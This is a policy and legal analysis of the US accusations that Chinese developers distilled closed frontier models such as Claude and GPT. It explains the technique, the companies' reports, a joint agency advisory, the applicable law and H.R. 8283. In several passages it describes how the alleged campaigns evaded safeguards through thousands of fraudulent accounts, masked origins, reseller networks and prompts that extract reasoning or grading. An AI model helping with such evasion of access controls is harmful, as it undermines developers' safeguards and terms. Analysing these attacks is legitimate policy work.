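# Legal and policy restrictions on the distillation of US frontier AI models by foreign competitors

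## What is distillation, and what are Chinese developers accused of?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for about a decade, mostly to turn their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Since early 2025, American companies, and later the US government, have accused Chinese developers of distilling US frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) on a large scale and without authorisation. US officials and think tanks call this adversarial distillation. The main corporate accusers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The companies they accuse include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. US officials have proposed sanctions, and the Chinese government calls the accusations baseless.

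The leading US models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service run by the owner or a licensed host, and never see the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A distiller therefore sends prompts to the model and trains another model on the answers, rather than copying the original.

### How the technique works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google set out the original form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They had image and speech recognition in mind rather than chatbots, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out. A model of this kind gives every possible output *i* a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

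$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number *T*, the temperature, is 1 in ordinary use. A higher *T* flattens the distribution, so that the unlikely outputs count for more. Write *p* for the teacher's probabilities at temperature *T*, *q* for the student's, and *y* for the correct output according to the training data. The student then learns by minimising

$$L = -\alpha T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; (1-\alpha)\log q_y^{(T=1)}$$

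The first term trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, the second trains it to give the correct answer, and α sets the balance between them. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on training, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the untrained student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. With α and *T* both at 1, the loss is −(0.90 log 0.60 + 0.08 log 0.30 + 0.02 log 0.10), or about 0.60. Its minimum is about 0.38, when the student's figures equal the teacher's. A student trained on the correct answer alone would learn to push Canberra towards 100% and everything else towards zero. The teacher's figures also show that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. Raising the temperature to 2 makes this more visible by changing the teacher's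 figures to 69%, 21% and 10%.

Customers of a closed model rarely get these probabilities. They use an API (application programming interface), through which software sends prompts and receives outputs, and the outputs are mostly text. For the prompt above, they would usually see just the word "Canberra". They can still train a student on pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting its weights to make each successive word of the teacher's answer more probable. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. Because the teacher samples its answers from its own distribution, a hundred requests would yield, on average, ninety Canberras, eight Sydneys and two Melbournes, and the average loss over many such samples approaches the first term of the formula. A large number of exchanges therefore partly makes up for the missing probabilities, which is one reason the accusations focus on how many exchanges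 took place.

A customer can get more out of each exchange by collecting reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. The student model then trains on the steps as well as the answer. The stronger model, or teacher, can also clean data that the customer already owns by correcting bad examples and removing useless ones. Or it can grade the student's answers against a list of criteria. The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more frequent. With this last method, the student may never train on text that the teacher wrote.

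In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a frontier model's answers help most when a developer enters a new domain and needs a first set of examples. The developer still has a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning before the model is finished.

Developers distil their own models because small models are cheaper to run; Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models this way, according to Toner. Academics distil other people's models for research, and developers mostly tolerate this so long as the result does not compete with them. Two early chatbots from American universities, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, were trained on GPT outputs. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites them as a precedent against the US position.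 American companies also use Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Thinking Machines did not have to evade an access ban.

### The companies' accusations

DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, on 20 January 2025. Within days OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. It also began to raise its concerns in private, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). That September, in exchanges with the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied that the model had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that the web pages used for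 its base model would have included some AI-written text. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had made R1 through a distillation attack. He pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, but that description does not show that any of the data came from OpenAI.

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions by masking where their requests came from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. The passages that Reuters quoted and The News carried don't include the number of accounts or requests, or how OpenAI linked them to DeepSeek. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond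 to Reuters. DeepSeek had still made no public reply in late April, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Google also reported an attack in February, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare noted.

The fullest company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it reported that three Chinese developers had nonetheless held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them via commercial resellers.

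| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against criteria, politically safe versions of sensitive answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
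| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the company that made distillation a political issue, accounts for less than 1% of the total, but its prompts match the techniques described above quite closely. In some, DeepSeek instructed Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. In others, it used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

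Anthropic published totals, its general methods of attribution and one approximate sample prompt. It did not publish logs, account records or comparisons between Claude's answers and the Chinese models' training data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Even a correct attribution would not show what the sender did with the answers. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing this. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies, but that public information did not show how much it had helped them.

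None of the three companies had issued an official statement a day after Anthropic's report, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). On 24 April, the day after a White House memorandum on the subject, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Anthropic has since also accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks through 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). This would be a larger campaign than the other three combined.

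The accusers have money at stake. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, costs $15 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that providers bill by), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune. A belief that K3 is a stolen product would help Anthropic keep its customers. Anthropic also used its February report to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported, on the grounds that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed if that progress rests partly on extracted capabilities. Anthropic is best placed to count requests to its own servers, and these interests don't make its figures false, but they are a reason to want someone else to examine the records.

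### The White House and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several routes of access to avoid detection. Johnson noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government got this information. According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), Kratsios also presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

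Moonshot had denied the rumour a day earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its corporate business, told reporters that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture and not from copying an existing model. The Southern Metropolis Daily report of his remarks, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026), also mentions Moonshot's reported plans to list in Hong Kong, so the company, too, has a financial interest in its denial. According to the same report, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation could not account for K3's performance, even though he sharply criticised the model's release.

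After Kratsios's post, people argued over when Moonshot could have used Fable. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), suspended it on 12 June because of a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July (Anthropic 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). Moonshot could therefore have used it for about three days in June and two weeks in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked on X that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xian left out Fable's initial release in June.

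That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. But Kratsios had claimed only that Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, and a developer can add fine-tuning data in the last weeks before a release. The dates therefore limit how much Fable could have contributed without ruling out the charge. Lambert judges that Fable "likely had no impact".

Beijing first responded directly to the charge about K3 on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson cited the short interval between the two releases, said the charge lacked "any actual evidence", and added that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

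### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI widened the charge to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the six had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement, a stronger claim than Toner was willing to make in April.

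The advisory is more detailed than any earlier government statement. For each company, it lists the US models and skills targeted, such as software engineering and customer-service dialogue for Alibaba, and coding and agentic functions for StepFun. It also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. (DeepSeek's technical report had limited the figure to the final training run of V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1.) But the company entries include no logs, account records or explanation of how the agencies know that a given US model's outputs were used to train a given Chinese model.

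The entry on DeepSeek has a further problem. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve US models to train R1 and V3. The developers' release dates do not fit:

| Date | DeepSeek release | US model on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | |
| 24 February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 |
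| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The original V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous, came out before most of the models on the list, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so they could not have been distilled from those later models. They could have been distilled from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and perhaps from "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini.

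DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for later versions, which could explain part of the discrepancy. R1-0528 could have drawn on Claude 3.7, and V3.2 on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which points to the original. Later versions also don't fit the stated period, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late even if "mid-2025" extends into August. The most likely explanation is probably careless drafting, in which the agencies took a list of every US model that DeepSeek had queried and attached it to the two best-known DeepSeek names. The queries may be real, but the discrepancy weakens the claim that particular outputs trained particular models, especially the suggestion that the R1 of January 2025 owed its abilities to the models on this list.

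Moonshot's list, which has 18 entries, also looks more like an inventory of the US models that Moonshot used than a list of violations. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one Google model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, and does not ban training a competitor. Moonshot could have run gpt-oss-20b on its own machines without an OpenAI account. Distilling it would not have involved unauthorised access or the "restricted proprietary" capabilities that the agencies say Chinese companies extract.

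The Chinese government answered within a day. Mao Ning, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), though she also said that she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). In a longer reply, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). Most of the statement, though, defends distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, which is an odd emphasis if Chinese companies have not been using it on US models. The spokesperson did not address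 the dates or the individual models, but objected to the rules that the companies had allegedly broken, saying that US developers abuse their market position by writing unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions, into their user agreements.

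## Do contracts and existing US law forbid it?

The user agreements that China's Commerce Ministry objected to are the clearest rules against distillation. But they bind only people who accept them, and breaking a contract isn't theft. Other US law can apply to a distiller who lies to get access, but it gives developers few rights over what a customer learns from a model's answers. No US court seems to have ruled on a case of this kind, so lawyers have to argue from related cases.

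### The contracts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses and API customers has a similar clause. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid access to Claude "to train competing AI models" without approval, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

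All three companies also exclude China. Google allows access only from an "available region", and mainland China isn't one. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ has reported that OpenAI's products are unavailable there too. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Since September 2025 it has refused any company that is more than 50% owned by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese firms had kept getting access through subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore breaks Anthropic's rule by opening an account, while Google's clause depends on where the user is.

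A developer that catches a distiller can quickly suspend the account it used. But a distiller with thousands of accounts under false names, as Anthropic described in February, loses little when one is suspended.

Suing for breach is slower and might bring in very little. Under Anthropic's terms, most disputes go to an arbitrator after a 45-day period for informal talks. The terms also exclude damages for lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company collected 3 million answers from Claude Fable 5, averaging 2,000 tokens each, it would pay $300,000 for those 6 billion tokens at $50 per million, excluding the charge for prompts. If the cap holds, Anthropic could recover at most about that much, whatever the resulting model is worth.

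The cap may not protect a customer who meant to do harm. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for a pure breach of contract. OpenAI's business agreement is tougher on customers, who can owe lost profits if they break the competition clause, and its cap on total liability does not apply to wilful misconduct.

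A developer that wins its case may also have trouble collecting, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. Arbitration awards are in principle easier to enforce, because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards, but a Chinese court can still refuse on grounds of public policy. The developer must also show that the Chinese company agreed to the contract. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller made the promise, and the developer would have to argue that the company behind the reseller induced the breach. Someone who trains on a collection of Claude's answers found online may not have agreed to any contract.

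No US developer appears to have sued a Chinese company over distillation. Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The difficulty of collecting from a Chinese company probably doesn't fully explain this. Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his own company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't seem to have sued xAI either, though xAI has plenty of assets in the United States. A lawsuit would probably also require a developer to produce its account records, which no developer has yet published.

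### Is it theft?

The word "theft" is common in the American debate over distillation. An article at Just Security, a law and policy site, describes "industrial-scale theft" by Chinese laboratories that take capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them, but also acknowledges that distillation is often legitimate. Legally, theft requires taking something that belongs to the victim, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that copyright, patent and trade secret law all fail to establish that ownership.

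Copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so AI-written text is protected only where a person has contributed enough of the expression. When Claude answers a distiller's prompt, no one at Anthropic writes the answer. The contracts make a copyright claim even harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in outputs to the customer and Google promises not to claim ownership. Anthropic's assignment is conditional on the customer's compliance, so a distiller who breaches the contract might not receive those rights. Anthropic would then keep any rights it had in the output, but it probably had none.

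Copyright can protect the software behind a model, but a distiller never sees that software. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, considers whether Anthropic could claim copyright in its selection of training data, as an editor can with an anthology. The claim would probably fail, because taking nearly everything on the internet is not a creative selection, and Claude's answers don't reveal what Anthropic selected. The distiller could also plead fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

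Patent law is also a poor fit. A patent covers a particular invention, such as a training method, and someone who sees only a model's answers does not copy the method that produced them. The law firm Fenwick notes in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that the student model may even have an entirely different architecture from the teacher model. US patents also generally don't apply abroad. According to Sokhansanj, the frontier developers have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

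Trade-secret law comes closer to forbidding distillation. Under the federal statute, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. A model's weights easily qualify, but its answers are harder to claim as secret because the developer sells them to anyone with an account. Anthropic's terms also treat outputs as the customer's confidential information, which makes it harder for Anthropic to call them its own secret.

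The best precedent for the developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance rates and let the public look up individual quotes online. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes, covering every combination of customer details in two zip codes. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that the collection of quotes could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. It also held that using a bot to take more than any human could gather by hand could be improper. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding of misappropriation.

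A developer could argue that Claude's answers are like those quotes, in that anyone may have a few but using thousands of false accounts to take millions is wrongful. The federal statute gives this argument some support because it lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a trade secret. This is probably the strongest case for calling distillation theft under existing law. Sokhansanj accepts that unusual efforts, such as coordinated proxy accounts, might teach a distiller more than an ordinary customer could learn.

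Sokhansanj still thinks the trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed, because *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. The database seems to be the decisive difference. Compulife's quotes were the contents of its database, so anyone with enough of them had copied part of it. Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights, so collecting any number of them does not copy the model. Anthropic would have to argue that the secret is Claude's general ability, which is what it sells. The statute also excludes reverse engineering from improper means. Sokhansanj would think differently if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning traces or the probabilities behind each word, but he finds no evidence that they have. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to explain a finished answer, but that would have produced a new explanation rather than access to a hidden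 trace.

*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that Congress amend H.R. 8283, a House bill on model extraction. The amendment would deem companies identified under the bill to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, so that they could be sanctioned under a 2022 law. IAPS's argument for the change is that extraction undermines both export controls and investment in American models. The proposal suggests that IAPS doesn't expect current law to be enough. Sokhansanj opposes such a change because a definition written for Chinese companies could spread into private lawsuits and give developers a new property right over text. He adds that the developers themselves have drawn on open-source software, published research and other people's writing.

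### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, is more promising because it concerns how someone gained access. It covers people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can sue if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating.

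But breaking the terms of service is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade private use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not their reasons for entering. The developers' no-competition clauses also restrict the reasons for use, so a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers is still within the access the account allows.

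A ban on Chinese users is different, because it restricts who may use the service. The Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers count as limits on access under the CFAA or whether contracts and policies do too. So it is unclear whether a Chinese company breaks the CFAA merely by using Claude from an unsupported region.

A CFAA claim is stronger once the developer has shut someone out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Breaching Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. This suggests that a developer should write to DeepSeek or Moonshot by name, because a company can more easily deny that it was banned if the developer only closed anonymous accounts.

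On false identities, Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The parallel with distillation is imperfect because those defendants reached records that the site would not have shown them under their own names, while a distiller using an invented name receives the same kind of answer as any other customer. But Anthropic would not have answered a Chinese company at all had it known who was asking. A court could rule either way, though a distiller that had already been banned would be in a much worse position.

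Wire fraud is a separate federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. It covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent by wire, including over the internet. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor that had won painting work by lying about its suppliers. The Court held that prosecutors need not show that the fraudster meant to cause a financial loss, so having paid full price looks like a weak defence for a distiller that gave a false name.

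Whether a distiller obtains *property* is less clear. The contractor in *Kousisis* obtained money, whereas a distiller obtains computing time and text, and the developer has signed away its rights in the text. Prosecutors also could not rely on the developer's right to choose its customers alone, because the Court ruled in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of information needed for a business decision is not property fraud. Computing time seems more likely to count as property, since developers sell it by the token. Only prosecutors can bring a wire-fraud charge, but a company could sue for fraud under state law.

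The company in the earlier example could collect its 3 million answers in two ways. In the first, it is based in a country that Anthropic serves, signs up in its own name, pays the $300,000 and trains a competing model. In the second, Anthropic closes its account and tells it to stay away, and the company collects the same answers through accounts under false names.

| Law | Pays openly | Returns under false names |
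|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breach, with damages probably capped at about $300,000 | Breach, if Anthropic can link the company to the accounts; the cap may not hold |
| Copyright | No | No |
| Patent | No, on these facts | No, on these facts |
| Trade secrets | Very unlikely | Unlikely, because the deception matters only if the answers are secret |
| CFAA | Probably not, after *Van Buren* | Plausible, for prosecutors and for Anthropic |
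| Wire fraud | Unlikely | Plausible, if computing time counts as property |

Even the open customer faces some risk of a fraud charge if it accepted the terms while planning to break them, because it then made a false promise. But that theory would turn many broken contracts into crimes, so courts would probably resist it. The two versions could produce the same student model, so nearly all the difference in legal risk comes from how the company got access.

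### The charge of a double standard

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). The department argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, and warned that compulsory paid licensing would put US AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, 2026). A week later the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory condemning Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models.

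Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the government "can't have it both ways": if American developers may train on the world's writing without permission, it is hard to see why Chinese developers commit an attack when they train on the outputs of American models. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, had similarly argued that the better AI companies defend training as fair use, the more they weaken their position against distillation. Unlike a newspaper article, which has a human author and an owner, a chatbot's answer usually has no copyright, which is why Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning.

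Poor coordination may explain part of the inconsistency. According to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, the Justice Department's filing surprised key agencies. The two documents still share the aim of helping American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones. That aim is coherent as trade policy, but it doesn't provide a principle for deciding who may train AI models on what material.

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that the wrong is deceptive access, not learning from text. Fair use is a defence against a copyright claim, and it doesn't excuse using a false identity to get the material. Anthropic's own copyright case supports the distinction. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

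This reply works against a company that lied to gain access, but not against one that paid openly and broke only the no-competition clause, because the objection to the second company really is to learning from text. Yet IAPS's March memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), defines an attack by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms, which would cover the second company too.

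A rule about access would also bind American developers. Reddit has sued Anthropic, accusing it of scraping users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Lichtenberg reported that critics brought up the case when Anthropic made its accusations in February. If terms of service bind DeepSeek when it collects Claude's answers, Reddit's terms would seem to bind Anthropic too.

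## What new restrictions are proposed, and how would they work?

Most of the new proposals rely on export controls and sanctions, which let the government restrict a foreign company without first proving theft or fraud in court, so the gaps in copyright and trade-secret law matter less. The most developed proposal is H.R. 8283, a House bill under which the Commerce Department would identify foreign distillers, publish their names and consider restricting trade with them.

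### From DeepSeek's R1 to NSTM-4

The early proposals were only loosely related to distillation. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off nearly all AI trade and research collaboration with China. That April, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very likely distilled US models unlawfully, but its recommendations mostly concerned chips. Proposals to punish distillers gained support after the companies made their accusations in February 2026.

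The White House addressed distillation on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, the memorandum from Kratsios's science office. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to telling US developers which foreign actors are attempting large-scale distillation and how. The administration would also help the companies coordinate their defences and develop best practices with them. On penalties, the administration promised only to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

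NSTM-4 doesn't ban anything, because a White House office can't create an offence by memorandum. It targets "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities. Developers can still distil their own models, and researchers can still train on the outputs of open-weight ones. Even the campaigns that Kratsios condemned are illegal only where they break an existing law, such as the CFAA. Just Security notes that, the day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

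### What H.R. 8283 counts as an attack

Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

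- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
- violate terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model.

Because of the word "or", breaking the terms of service is enough to count as an attack under H.R. 8283. The bill sets no minimum number of queries and doesn't require the distiller to have lied to anyone. It would therefore treat the customer in the earlier example who paid openly as having carried out an attack, although under existing law that customer probably committed only a breach of contract.

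The bill also gives the developers some control over what counts as an attack. If OpenAI widened its ban on training competing models to cover training any model, the bill would cover more conduct without a vote in Congress.

The bill avoids the dispute over who owns a model's answers. A developer qualifies as a model's "owner" if it has contractual rights to restrict access to the model, so it doesn't need a copyright or a trade secret in the answers. But the bill protects only closed models, so querying gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight OpenAI model on the agencies' list for Moonshot, could not count as an attack.

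Commerce would rarely have direct evidence of why someone sent a query, so the bill lets it infer the purpose from "the totality of circumstances". These include the volume and timing of the queries, whether they concentrate on particular capabilities, whether several accounts act together, and whether the activity matches another model's development schedule. The MiniMax campaign, as Anthropic describes it, fits these criteria well.

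The bill seems to require proof of what the queries were for, but not that anyone trained a model on the answers. The government therefore wouldn't need evidence of training, which the public accusations lack. This also makes mistakes more likely. A company that gives its programmers a Claude-based coding tool would send many similar requests from many accounts, and if it were also developing a model, the timing of the requests might match that work. Commerce could consider the innocent explanation, but the bill doesn't specify how strong the inference about purpose must be.

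### Whom the bill covers

The penalties apply to an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. Clause (A) of the definition covers companies located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is there. China, Hong Kong, Macau and Russia are countries of concern, and the government could designate others from an existing export-control list. Clause (B) covers companies that a clause (A) company directs or controls. But clause (C) covers any foreign person who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack, wherever that person is.

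Suppose a Toronto software company opens a Claude account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a rival coding assistant on 5,000 answers without Anthropic's approval. This breaks Anthropic's terms, so it counts as an attack, and because the company is foreign, clause (C) makes it an entity of concern. A Seattle company that did the same would not be an entity of concern, and neither would xAI, despite Musk's testimony.

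The bill's official title refers to "foreign adversaries", so the sponsors may not have meant to cover Canadian start-ups. Commerce could decline to pursue an ally's company, but the text doesn't require it to.

The bill's treatment of resellers is even stranger. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly provides accounts so that entities of concern can get around location restrictions. Services that help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression are exempt on that basis alone. But the blocking sanctions apply only to entities of concern, and an independent reseller in Vietnam might not be one, because it is outside China, takes no orders from a Chinese company and arguably conducts no attack itself. The Toronto company would therefore be easier to sanction than the reseller that supplied thousands of false accounts.

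The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The only amendment it adopted, Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to Commerce and did not change either definition. Huizenga's June proposal to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), includes the committee's changes and keeps the word "or" and clause (C).

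### From assessment to sanctions

If the amended bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June (180 days) to work with the other agencies that oversee export policy and determine who had conducted attacks and who had supplied fraudulent accounts. The agencies would also have to estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two years, identify any government that had helped, and assess the economic and security damage. A report to Congress would be due by 30 July (210 days), with annual updates for three years. The report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

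Commerce would also publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List, naming those that had conducted or directed attacks "in the past year". A list based on an assessment finished in June 2027 would cover attacks since about June 2026. Moonshot's alleged use of Fable in June and July 2026 would fall close to that cutoff. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would be too old, though the same companies could be listed if they had continued. A name could stay on the list for up to five years, and the bill provides no procedure for appeal or removal.

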